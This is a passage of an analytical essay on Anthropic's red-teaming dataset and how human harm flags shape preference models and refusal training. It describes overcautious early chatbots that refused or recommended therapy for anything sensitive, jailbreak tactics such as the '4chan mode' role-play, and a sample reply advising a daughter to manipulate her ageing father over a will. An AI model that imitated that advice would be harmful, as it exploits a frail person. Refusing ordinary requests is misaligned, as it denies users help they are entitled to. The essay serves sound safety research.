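The sample also overrepresents attacks on the 52B RLHF model, which make up half of it but only 8% of all attacks. To protect the reviewers, Anthropic let them read a short preview of each conversation and skip any they preferred not to open. If they skipped child abuse more often than insults, the tags make child abuse look rarer in the attacks than it was. The datasheet describes tags for 1,000 conversations, but *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) reports tags on only 742 in the released file. Skipping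 might explain part of the shortfall.

### Sorting the whole collection

The tagged sample covers about 3% of the data. To get an overview of the rest, Ganguli and colleagues mapped the transcripts. They ran each one through the 52B prompted model, averaged the numbers the model uses to represent the text internally, and compressed the result into two coordinates, so that conversations on similar subjects appear close together. Then they circled the visible clusters by hand and named them.

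Some clusters of attacks were predictable, such as requests for discriminatory or offensive replies. Others surprised the researchers, including a small one about animal abuse and another in which workers subtly tried to draw out misinformation. In a cluster of 916 attacks, workers tried to obtain personal information, and the chatbot made up some of the addresses it gave them.

Harandizadeh and her co-authors counted the attacks on each subject. They used a program that groups texts with similar content and lists each group's typical words, and then matched the groups to kinds of harm by hand. The program found 38 topics. These are the ten largest and four of the smaller ones, with the attacks that fitted no topic in the last row:

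| Topic | Attacks | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Racist language | 3,484 | 8.9% |
| Theft | 3,135 | 8.0% |
| Sex and adult content | 2,877 | 7.4% |
| Talk with or about the chatbot itself | 2,463 | 6.3% |
| Personal information | 1,713 | 4.4% |
| Making and selling drugs | 1,601 | 4.1% |
| Violence | 1,469 | 3.8% |
| Bombs | 838 | 2.2% |
| Offensive language about gay and transgender people | 659 | 1.7% |
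| Hacking | 626 | 1.6% |
| Suicide | 311 | 0.8% |
| Covid-19 | 266 | 0.7% |
| Insults that start with a given letter | 172 | 0.4% |
| Kidnapping | 166 | 0.4% |
| No topic | 11,365 | 29.2% |

The three largest topics make up about a quarter of all attacks. The fourth largest is hardly a harm, since its typical words include "robot", "AI" and "sorry".

These counts differ from Anthropic's own results, which shows how much they depend on how the conversations are sorted. The count for personal information is nearly double Anthropic's 916, even though the company removed conversations containing it before the release. Theft is the second largest topic, but none of the five most common tags mentions it. Bombs are the eighth largest topic, and Harandizadeh and colleagues file them under terrorism and organised crime, which was one of the less common tags. Presumably many reviewers tagged questions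 about bombs as violence instead. The apparent rarity of terrorism in this data therefore partly reflects how the conversations were labelled.

The sorting can also hide harms that drew few attacks, because the researchers set the minimum size of a topic at 150 attacks. None of the 38 topics concerns inheritance or elderly relatives, and the only one matched to non-violent unethical behaviour is about pranks, with 313 attacks. Workers could still have made 100 attacks about wills, which would be among the 11,365 that the program left unsorted.

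These figures fit poorly with the 2024 comparison of six exercises, which found that crowdsourced teams typically keep to areas where attacks succeed easily. Harandizadeh and colleagues found that workers gave themselves the top success rating in about 28% of attacks that sought help with crime and other malicious acts, but in only 21% of those involving discrimination and hateful language. Racist language was still the largest topic. On Anthropic's map, too, requests for advice on violence succeeded more often than attempts to get offensive language. Anthropic's memo on the research reports that workers judged attacks about misinformation more successful than those about digital piracy. Perhaps workers preferred attacks that were easy to write over ones that were likely to work.

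The attacks on the prompted models matter most for training, since the 52B version supplied the comparisons. The same counts suggest that the broad mix of harms in these attacks was typical. Discrimination and hateful language account for about 25% of attacks on prompted models and 26% of attacks on the other models. Personal information is an exception, accounting for 6% of attacks on prompted models and 2% of the rest. Workers didn't know which model they had, so they can't have chosen this topic to suit the model. They may have lost interest in the topic over the months, as Anthropic moved on to other models. The prompted models may also have given out addresses more readily, which would affect the counts because the program that sorted the attacks used the chatbot's replies as well as the workers' messages.

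Several of the smaller topics follow the news of the time. Workers made 445 attacks about Donald Trump and other American presidents, 266 about Covid-19, and 192 about Russia and Ukraine, where a full-scale war began about halfway through the collection. If workers took these ideas from the news, the press helped to influence which harms they probed. The topics are also very American, as one would expect from workers who all lived in the United States. None concerns the politics of any country besides the US, Russia and Ukraine. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that institutions in the Global North create the overwhelming majority of red-teaming datasets, with very little input from elsewhere.

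### Irrelevant prompts and named groups

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the HH dataset, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues sorted the prompts in the comparisons instead of the transcripts. Their ten groups include racism, theft, pranks, sexual content, violence, drugs and one they called irrelevant. Their method puts every prompt into one of the ten, so it hides a rare harm inside a larger group instead of leaving it unsorted.

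The irrelevant group contains prompts that seem unlikely to draw out anything harmful. One worker asked what noises dinosaurs made, and another asked whether time flows only forward. But one of the published examples from this group is a pun mocking a Spanish accent, which some people would find offensive, so the auditors' line between harmful and irrelevant is debatable. Their broader complaint is that no label in the data separates attacks by severity, so a question about alphabet soup counts the same as a question about a violent crime.

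Ganguli and colleagues took the frequency of the tag "Other" as some evidence that people discover kinds of attack that no existing list contains, which was one of their reasons for leaving the task open. Some of the attacks with this tag may be of that kind, but others may be harmless, like the question about dinosaurs, and the tag does not distinguish between the two.

The auditors also compared how often each of 50 words that describe groups of people appeared in the harmless and helpful parts of the HH dataset. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more frequent in the helpful part, where people asked about things like cooking, history and holidays. When the auditors removed every comparison whose prompt contained any of the 50 words, the training set shrank by only about 4%.

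The imbalance follows from the topics people chose. Harandizadeh and colleagues counted 428 attacks about Jews and 238 about Muslims, and classed both topics as attempts to get discriminatory replies. These words therefore appear disproportionately in hostile conversations in the training comparisons, and the audit found that models trained on this data refuse harmless questions about some groups far more often than about others. The attacks also reflect what workers expected to be offensive about Muslims and Jews, who might have chosen to test other things. Anthropic's demographic survey did not ask about religion, so the number of workers from either group is unknown.

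### Attacks that nobody made

Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for a harmful program, such as one that knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic, even though the models had been trained partly on Python code. Workers did ask about hacking, so they had thought of the harm, but apparently not of having the chatbot write the tool.

Anthropic's staff discovered that they could make the RLHF model misbehave by asking it to play a malevolent character, for example by telling it to enter "4chan mode", after a web forum notorious for offensive posts. Ganguli and colleagues report that this kind of attack is absent from the workers' data, a stranger omission given that the instructions had suggested having the AI talk like someone with extremist views. The suggestion was not enough to get role-play tested properly, either because few workers took it up or because they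 never turned it into the kind of attack that worked for the staff.

Copyright is another example. Specialists who tested DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, had raised concerns about copyright and trademarks, which Ganguli and colleagues list among the harms their own project did not uncover. Workers on the project asked how to download pirated films, but they seem not to have tested whether the model itself would copy protected work.

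Gaps like these can arise because nobody thought of the harm, nobody had the expertise to test it, or the task discouraged people from trying. Red-teamers may not have thought of malicious code, since in early 2022 few people outside the field had seen a chatbot write a program, and Anthropic had introduced this one as an assistant for conversation. Ganguli and colleagues lean towards a lack of expertise as the explanation. Role-play may also have required expertise, in this case about how RLHF models behave. Staff could build that up by experimenting with one model, while workers switched between models without knowing it. Child abuse and self-harm are rare rather than missing, and the task is a likely cause, since it invited people to avoid whatever upset them.

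Counting attacks by topic does not always reveal a lack of expertise. Workers made hundreds of attacks about bombs and well over a thousand about drugs, but Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether they knew enough chemistry or weaponry to judge the answers. Although these topics appear well covered, some of the flags may be little better than guesses.

The transcripts alone don't show which reason applies, but each reason would have led workers to respond differently to an explicit invitation. If Anthropic had added a line saying that requests for code were welcome, workers who hadn't thought of code should have written competent requests. Those who lacked expertise would have written vague ones or been unable to tell whether the resulting program did any damage. A similar line about child abuse would probably have changed little, because people who were avoiding the subject would have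 kept avoiding it.

A low count does not mean that workers considered a harm unimportant. Some may avoid writing attacks about child abuse because they think it is the worst harm on the list. McCombs and Shaw asked voters directly what the government should concentrate on, but Anthropic asked its workers only to make a chatbot misbehave, and the surveys it reported were about demographics and well-being. Self-harm is also not rare in every safety dataset. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared five newer datasets and found that one, WildGuardMix, emphasises self-harm, while another concentrates on privacy.

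Anthropic never claimed that the dataset covered every harm. Besides the caution in the datasheet, Ganguli and colleagues argue that the possible harms of a general-purpose model are unbounded, so any collection will be incomplete. This is a good answer to anyone who uses the dataset as a catalogue of what can go wrong, but a weaker one to concerns about training, because the preference model learned from the examples in whatever proportions the workers supplied, regardless of the datasheet's warning.

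### How few people chose the topics

About 50 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, roughly 31,200 in total and an average of 620 each. The other 274 workers wrote about 7,800, an average of 28 each.

The effective number of contributors measures this imbalance. It is calculated by squaring each worker's share of the attacks, adding up the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. It would be 324 if all 324 workers had written equally many attacks, and 1 if one person had written them all. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

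If everyone within each group wrote the same number of attacks, each of the 50 prolific workers wrote 1.6% of the total (0.8 ÷ 50 = 0.016), and each of the other 274 wrote about 0.073% (0.2 ÷ 274 ≈ 0.00073).

50 × 0.016² + 274 × 0.00073² ≈ 0.0128 + 0.00015 ≈ 0.01295

1 ÷ 0.01295 ≈ 77

By this measure, the collection is as concentrated as one in which 77 people each wrote the same number of attacks. The figure of 77 is an upper bound, because uneven output within either group raises the sum of squares and so lowers the effective number. For example, if ten of the 50 prolific workers had written half of that group's attacks, the effective number would fall to about 50.

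Of the 38 topics, 28 contain fewer attacks than the average prolific worker wrote, so one person's habits could account for a whole topic. Researchers could check whether any topic did come from one person, because the public file includes an anonymous number for each worker. Ganguli and colleagues tested whether the prolific workers had distorted their main comparison of models and found no significant effect. That test measured how successful the attacks were and how harmful the replies were, but not whether the mix of topics would look the same without a few very prolific workers.

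Template attacks, which the pay encouraged, inflate the counts further. Asking for an insulting term for each of ten groups, starting with each letter of the alphabet, yields 260 requests. Such requests were common enough to form their own cluster on Anthropic's map. Ganguli and colleagues call template attacks low-quality, and many are redundant according to the datasheet, but they stayed in the release. Harandizadeh and colleagues' program put 172 attacks in the topic for insults that start with a given letter, and it may have put variants in its other topics about insults. Even without those variants, this topic contains more attacks than the kidnapping topic.

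## How a reply comes to be flagged as harmful

At every turn, whatever the topic, the red-teamer flagged the more harmful of two replies. The preference model learns from these flags, which leave out much of what the red-teamer knew when making them.

### A pair with no good reply

Suppose a red-teamer writes that her father's will splits his house between her and her brother, and that she wants all of it. One reply suggests telling her father that her brother has been stealing from him, and keeping her brother away until her father signs a new will. The other suggests bringing up the will when her father is tired and sitting next to him when he talks to the lawyer. Both replies help her exploit him. She can't reject both, so she flags the one about stealing, and the advice to wait until he is tired enters the training data as the better reply.

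The strength of the annotator's preference measures only how much better she found one reply than the other, not how bad either was. The comparisons that Bai and colleagues discarded for weak preferences could therefore have contained two terrible replies or two good ones.

Her reason is missing too. She may object to the lie, or to cutting a man off from his son, or she may think this plan is more likely to work.

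If the other reply had been a garbled sentence about paper, or a polite refusal suggesting that the father see a lawyer alone, instead of the advice about tiredness, the annotator would still have flagged the reply about stealing. The data would contain the same judgment in every case, that the other reply was better, whether that reply was manipulative, useless or good.

Anthropic asked workers to pick the worse reply, which matches their task of provoking bad behaviour. When workers had to provoke bad behaviour but pick the least harmful reply, Bai and colleagues noticed that some got confused, which often led to errors in the data. But Bai and colleagues acknowledge that data on worse replies give models little guidance about how to answer a harmful request well.

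### The case for comparing

Comparisons are quick, and annotators don't have to agree on a definition of harm first. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to turn into rules. Most people could say which advice about the will is worse, though few could write a definition of harm that explains why.

Comparing two replies also cancels out differences in raters' strictness, which affect ratings on a scale. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Their example of a 0 was a question about today's weather in Seattle, and their example of a 100 was a question about trafficking children across borders. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower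 ones. Suppose a strict rater would give the two replies about the will 90 and 70, and a lenient rater 40 and 20. Their ratings differ by 50 points on each reply, but both raters would flag the first reply as the more harmful one.

This advantage may be small. The traits that Li and colleagues measured explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 27% for features of the prompts, although people may also differ in strictness for reasons the study did not measure. Comparing replies also doesn't remove differences in priorities. Someone who cares most about honesty and someone who cares most about protecting frail people could flag different replies about the will, however strict they are. Raters in the study also tended to rate direct dangers, such as crime and self-harm, as more harmful than psychological or social harms. Red-teamers with the same tendency would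 pick out a violent reply more reliably than a manipulative one.

Still, the flags were far from random. Bai and colleagues tested their preference model on Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, in which workers had judged each reply on its own. The model gave significantly lower scores to the replies that the workers considered harmful. It had therefore learned something like an absolute distinction from many relative choices, at least for the rude and demeaning language that Facebook's workers were looking for.

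### How good the better replies were

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* checked how often the reply that training would treat as better was actually good. It developed a set of categories from a reading of 400 conversations, then applied them to a random 10% of the 42,000 preferred replies, or about 4,200.

| Category | What the reply does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
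| Unhelpful | Fails to answer, for example by writing nonsense, repeating the request or asking for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request, or expresses harmful opinions about a minority group | 43.7% |

Fewer than one in eight of the replies that workers chose as better was a proper refusal or a useful explanation. When the better reply was harmful, the worker had been given two harmful replies, as in the pair about the will. The auditors call this an "illusion of choice", because anyone who reads the data as a record of harmless replies will assume that the workers had a harmless one to choose.

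Anthropic's collection method probably produced many such pairs, because the model had few safeguards and each conversation continued from the flagged reply. By the third turn, the model might be adding to its own advice about deceiving the father, which makes two bad replies more likely.

The sample is large enough that chance should move these percentages by only about 1.5 points either way. The auditors' judgment is a bigger source of doubt. They also wrote the paper, and they labelled each conversation only once, so there is no way to tell how often a second reader would have disagreed. They acknowledge both limitations.

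Some of their categories are also debatable. A reply that asks why the daughter wants the whole house might count as unhelpful because it requests more information, though many people would consider it sensible. It is also unclear how to categorize a correct answer to a harmless question, such as the one about the noises dinosaurs made. If the auditors treated every direct answer as compliance with an attack, they overstated the harmful share. But even if a third of the replies in the harmful category belonged elsewhere, about 29% of the better replies would still be harmful.

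### Agreement on whether an attack worked

Red-teamers rated the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4. Their ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and by their own account they succeeded about 35% of the time. To check whether other people agreed, Ganguli and colleagues also asked the three reviewers who tagged each of the 1,000 sampled conversations to rate the attack's success.

They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 attacks. They both call 25 of them successes and 55 failures, and they disagree on the other 20, so they agree 80% of the time. Of their 200 verdicts, 70 are "success", or 35%. If both reviewers guessed at random but kept that 35% rate, they would both say "success" in 12.25% of cases (0.35 × 0.35) and both say "failure" in 42.25% (0.65 × 0.65), so they would agree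 54.5% of the time by chance.

Kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

(0.80 − 0.545) ÷ (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With more than two raters, the calculation uses the average agreement across all pairs.

Ganguli and colleagues report a kappa of 0.32 among the red-teamer and the three reviewers on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when they counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and anything lower as failure. Using the same split, the kappa among the reviewers alone was 0.55. The researchers describe these results as poor to fair agreement, consistent with what Xu and colleagues had found at Facebook.

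The lowest figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because Fleiss's kappa ignores the order of the ratings and treats a 3 against a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 against a 4. For the yes-or-no ratings, if reviewers called about 35% of attacks successful, as the red-teamers did, a kappa of 0.55 means that two reviewers disagreed on roughly one attack in five. An attack success rate can therefore change noticeably with the judge, and even when the judge is automated, someone has to decide what it should count as a success.

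Leaving out the red-teamer raised the yes-or-no figure only slightly. Red-teamers knew what they had been trying to get the model to say, so they may have counted a reply as a success when it looked tame to someone who didn't know their aim. The reviewers also shared a Slack channel where they could ask questions and discuss examples, which may have made their standards more similar.

These kappas all measure agreement about whole attacks. For the choice between two replies, Bai and colleagues compared their workers' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers on about 320 pairs and found about 63% agreement. Random choices would agree half the time, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI had screened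 its labelers for their ability to spot harmful output, while Anthropic had selected its workers mainly for interesting conversation.

The 63% is an unreliable measure of the harm flags, though. The pairs came from a collection where about two thirds of the comparisons were about helpfulness, and Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was poor. The figure also measures workers' agreement with researchers rather than with each other. Anthropic's data contain only one worker's choice for each pair, so nobody can use them to calculate how often two red-teamers would have flagged the same reply.

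### Judging instructions that nobody tested

The red-teamers may lack expertise in weapons and chemistry. This matters more when both replies in a pair give recipes, because the worker has to know which one would work. Anyone can flag a recipe when the other reply is a refusal.

Someone without that knowledge will probably judge by appearances, such as length, confidence and technical vocabulary. They could then flag a long, confident recipe that produces nothing, and a short one that works would enter the data as the better reply. The audit suggests that pairs in which neither reply was a refusal were common, though it doesn't show how many were technical.

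Workers may not have checked replies even when they could. In the helpfulness task, Bai and colleagues found that people often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking on them. The researchers hadn't expected much fact-checking, and workers who earned a fixed amount per task had little reason to do it.

Ganguli and colleagues suggest bringing in specialist organisations or letting workers mark attacks that need expertise to evaluate. The second option is much cheaper and would let researchers set the doubtful comparisons aside, though it would not make any flag more accurate. Anthropic also asked workers how actionable the replies were but got no clear signal, possibly because the workers lacked the same expertise.

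### The same request in different words

Even people who understand a request may judge it by its phrasing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this in the PluriHarms ratings. They used a program to find seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings, and judged three of the pairs to differ only in wording. People who respond to the content of a request should rate both prompts in such a pair similarly.

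The question in one pair was how to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous levels by changing the boron that controls it. Another pair's question was how to take an app apart to find its security flaws, and the last pair's was where executives at the bank Goldman Sachs had studied.

| Pair | Average rating of each wording | Raters whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
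| App security | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Goldman Sachs | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of the 281 comparisons differed by more than 30 points, while 70.8% differed by 15 or less. One person gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. The averages barely changed for two of the pairs. On the app question, large individual changes in opposite directions must have nearly cancelled out. Such changes are less of a concern when many people judge each item, but in Anthropic's task only one person does.

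It is less certain that the wording caused these changes. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and those decisions are open to challenge. One reactor prompt is about ignoring alarms, which sounds like sabotage, while the other is about maximising power output, which a reckless manager might want. The two questions about Goldman Sachs are both harmless, but they concern different facts.

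The raters also never saw exactly the same prompt twice, so there is no measure of how much their ratings would have varied even if the wording had stayed the same. In another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people on two reworded pairs, but the survey adds little. They report that about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more, and that the average shift across the two pairs was 17.7 points. It is hard to see how two people could have moved the averages that far.

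They also found that raters who were less consistent within a type of harm were more lenient, giving ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Leniency is more of a problem for judgments of attack success than for choices between replies, where it cancels out.

Applying this to the flags takes some caution, because people in PluriHarms rated requests one at a time rather than comparing replies. Seeing two replies side by side could help workers notice that they give the same advice. But workers still have to pick one, or give the weakest preference and have the comparison thrown away. If two replies offer the same plan for the father's will and one sounds more sinister, tone may well decide which gets the flag.

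### What people say when they can explain

A comment box would recover some of the missing reasons. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied one in a task about images AI had generated from adversarial prompts. In the study, 637 people judged 1,000 images, with each person seeing about 50. Participants rated how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it, and chose from set reasons such as violence, sexual content and stereotyping. They could also add a comment, and they left 5,372 comments in total.

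Many comments described harm that the predefined reasons did not cover. Words for fear appeared 233 times, most often about violent images but also about images that participants had marked as not harmful. Sadness came up 62 times, and 168 comments expressed confusion. Some people found distorted faces disturbing, although a developer would probably treat them as a quality problem. Others judged the prompt separately from the image, as in "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is".

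That last distinction applies to red-teaming because a worker who has just asked for something vile may judge the request as well as the replies, and the flag doesn't show whether they did. Wang and colleagues also found that, on average, every demographic group they compared thought the images would harm others more than themselves, though the gap was smaller for women than for men and smallest for Black participants. Anthropic asked only which reply was more harmful, without saying to whom. For the advice about the will, one worker might consider the harm to the father and another how unpleasant the reply was to read.

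The comments come disproportionately from people who like to explain themselves, since a third of the participants left none and 90 people left more than 20 each. Anthropic's workers might also have commented less often, because images may provoke stronger feelings than text and because time spent writing would have cost the workers money under a fixed payment per task. Still, participants commented on about 17% of the images they saw, even though comments were optional. At that rate, an optional box beside Anthropic's 42,000 comparisons would have produced about 7,000 explanations of what the workers thought was harmful.

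## How chosen attacks become refusals in training

Because the workers gave no explanations, the preference model could learn only from the conversation, the two replies and the flag. To turn these into refusals, Anthropic first fitted the preference model's scores to the flags, then used the scores to change what the chatbot wrote. The red-teamers' choice of attacks affects both stages.

### The loss, harm by harm

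Training adjusts the preference model's scores to reduce the loss, which measures how badly they fit the flags. If x is the conversation and r(x, reply) is a reply's score:

Loss = −mean of log σ(r(x, less harmful) − r(x, more harmful))

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a worker would make the recorded choice. Anthropic had published an equivalent formula in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), and Bai and colleagues kept that setup.

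When a worker flags instructions for slipping a latch and the other reply is a refusal, the loss for that comparison is 0.69 if the two replies have equal scores. It falls to 0.13 if the refusal scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training reduces the loss, so it raises the refusal's score relative to that of the instructions.

Every comparison counts equally, so grouping them by harm category leaves the total unchanged. If each comparison belongs to exactly one category:

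Loss = (share of category 1 × average loss in category 1) + (share of category 2 × average loss in category 2) + …

If the comparisons have the same mix of topics as the transcripts, racist language has a weight of 0.089 and kidnapping a weight of 0.004. A given improvement on racist language lowers the loss about 21 times as much as the same improvement on kidnapping. The helpfulness data shrinks both weights further, because only 44,000 of the 140,000 comparisons in Anthropic's main training set came from red-teaming. Kidnapping would make up roughly 0.13% of the total.

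A small weight hurts the model's fit to a category less than these figures suggest. If the model could adjust its scores for each category independently, any weight above zero would lead to the same best fit, because fitting kidnapping badly would not improve the fit to any other category. The weights matter because all categories share the same parameters, and because Bai and colleagues went through the data only once, so the few examples in a rare category had little opportunity to change those parameters.

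Rare categories also produce unreliable estimates. If 60% of workers would prefer a refusal on some topic, a set of ten comparisons will show a majority against refusing about one time in six. With a thousand comparisons, that would practically never happen.

Developers can change how much each kind of data counts in the loss. Bai and colleagues tried multiplying the harmlessness part by up to 10, and got the best average accuracy with a multiplier of 2 or 3. They could have done the same for kidnapping if they had labelled the comparisons by topic, but a multiplier has no effect on a category with no comparisons in the data.

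### Scores for harms that nobody probed

A category with no comparisons adds no term to the loss, so nothing in this stage checks the preference model's scores in that category. If no comparisons cover pressuring an ageing parent over a will, for example, the model will still score a reply on that subject, but it will extrapolate from comparisons on other subjects and from whatever it learned earlier.

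Preference models can extrapolate far beyond their training data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two preference models on 1,000 comparisons from one field, which made them favour harmful advice in seven others.

A preference model's scores can also depend on the earlier training of the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied preference models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When two of these models scored one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based one ranked "Love" highest and the Llama-based one ranked "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. In the researchers' own training runs, it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely remove this kind of difference. The models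 were small, the answers were very short, and none of the tests involved refusals. Still, if leanings from earlier training survive tens of thousands of comparisons, they presumably have more influence on subjects the comparisons don't cover.

Before training Anthropic's preference models on any flags, Bai and colleagues trained them on comparisons made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. A model with this unusual early training may already favour a thorough, practical answer to a question about family property.

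Anthropic's results on mixing data give another reason to expect this. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense, because a red-teamer would flag a helpful answer to a question about burglary. Models trained on a mixture handled both kinds, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions.

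Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data may in effect classify each request first and then apply the matching standard. If so, red-team attacks teach it which requests to treat as harmful. It could mistake a question about pressuring a parent over a will for ordinary family advice, judge the answers on helpfulness, and score a fluent plan above a refusal. Leaving a harm out of the attacks would then favour compliance. This is a conjecture, and testing it requires experiments on harms left out of training.

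Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute the same conflict to missing information, since the preference model's training data don't show whether a worker was judging helpfulness or harm. They trained a version that gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one number, and used it to detect the conflict in the HH data. Penalising replies with a wide range greatly reduced how often the model favoured a harmful answer to a jailbreak, a request worded to get around refusal training. Their method needs data in which the two standards disagree, so it may not detect a conflict on a subject that only one group of workers covered.

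### Choosing the prompts

In the second stage, the chatbot writes replies to a set of prompts and training tries to maximise this quantity:

Reward = preference score − penalty weight × drift

Drift (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the chatbot's probabilities for different replies have moved from the starting model's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty on drift keeps the chatbot close to the kind of text on which the preference model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer to everything.

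The prompts are a second point of selection. Bai and colleagues took 137,000 prompts from the comparisons by removing the final replies. A language model wrote another 369,000, nearly three quarters of all the prompts, after reading about ten good human queries as examples.

A harm can appear in the comparisons but not in the prompts, or the reverse. If the comparisons cover wills but the prompts do not, the preference model may score replies about wills accurately, but those scores never directly train the chatbot. If a model-written prompt raises a harm that no worker tried to elicit, training pushes the chatbot towards whatever replies the preference model happens to score highly. Malicious code was probably missing from both, since Bai and colleagues report that neither contained a significant amount of code.

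The workers' flags also affected the prompts, because each conversation continued from the reply they had flagged as more harmful. A third-turn prompt therefore already contained two bad answers from the assistant. In training, the chatbot wrote only the last reply in such a conversation, whereas in normal use it writes every reply. Bai and colleagues found that a mismatch of this kind explained a significant part of why workers rated their final models lower than the scores had predicted.

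Rafailov and colleagues' own method removes this second selection by training the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model or reinforcement learning. The loss has the same form and splits into categories in the same way, but the only prompts are the attacks in the comparisons.

### What a flag is worth

The gap between two scores depends on how consistently people prefer one reply to the other. If a share p of workers prefer the refusal, the best-fitting gap is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Rafailov and colleagues show that the ideal result of the second stage multiplies the odds of one reply against another by e^(gap ÷ penalty weight). With a penalty weight of 1, the multiplier is p ÷ (1 − p).

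The last column below applies this to a chatbot that refuses 10% of the time before training and otherwise complies.

| Workers who prefer the refusal | Fitted gap | Odds of refusing multiplied by | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 19 | 68% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 20% | −1.39 | 0.25 | 3% |

The choice of attacks determines whether a request gets a row in this table, and the flags determine the sign and size of its gap. If workers can't tell a dangerous recipe from a useless one and flag at random, the gap is zero, and training doesn't change the chatbot's preference between the two recipes.

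Even if workers made a request many times, the HH dataset may not contain a pair of replies in which a refusal was the better one, because so few of the better replies were refusals. When both replies help the daughter get her father's house, the preference model can only learn from other conversations how either compares with a refusal.

For a chatbot to learn to refuse a request, the preference model has to score a refusal higher than the other replies to the same request. Giving low scores to everything about wills doesn't help, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that raising or lowering the scores of all replies to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the chatbot that training should produce.

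These figures assume that workers choose independently and with stable probabilities, that the preference model fits those probabilities exactly, and that reinforcement learning finds the best possible chatbot. Bai and colleagues checked the preference model's fit on comparisons they had held back from training. Scores from the combined helpful and harmless data were slightly under-confident, meaning workers preferred the higher-scoring reply a little more often than the gap in scores implied. The check covered only the kinds of conversation workers had, so it can't show how well the model fits for harms they didn't probe.

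A penalty weight of 1 is the least realistic assumption. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, and since drift typically stayed below 100, the penalty took less than 0.1 off the score. At that weight, the chatbot ends up refusing practically always, even in the 60% row. Going from 10% refusals to 100% is a drift of about 2.3, so the penalty is only 0.0023 points, while the average score rises by about 0.36 points.

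With such a weak penalty, the sign of the gap decides where training eventually leads. The size of the gap mainly affects how fast training gets there, because a larger gap gives a stronger push at each step. A slim majority of flags could therefore lead to near-universal refusal if training ran long enough.

A chatbot also has to produce a refusal before training can reward it. If it refuses a request once in ten thousand attempts, training may have little effect even when the preference model scores refusing much higher than complying. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes the general point that scoring errors do little harm when they concern replies a chatbot hardly ever writes, so a preference model's effect depends on the chatbot it trains.

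The percentages also don't show who disagrees or how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that under this loss, preference models rank replies by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a reply to the alternatives. Suppose 60% of workers find some advice about a will slightly less objectionable than a curt refusal, while 40% regard it as abuse of the father. The advice gets the higher score because a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

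### Why the chatbots learned to refuse and little else

Many of the chatbots that Bai and colleagues trained early in the project gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

The scores supported this explanation. The chatbot's replies to red-team prompts scored near the top of the range in the comparisons, while its replies to helpfulness prompts scored well within it. A chatbot can do very well on red-team prompts by learning to recognise a harmful request and answer "I can't answer that", which takes much less skill than helping someone edit a letter. The weak penalty may also have contributed, although the researchers warn that these results come from an earlier stage with a somewhat different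 setup.

More red-team data of the same kind would not have solved the problem. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a chatbot that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. It might ask the daughter who wants her father's house what had happened between her and her brother, and explain that a will made under pressure can be invalid. The data contained very little of this because workers always steered the conversation towards the worse reply.

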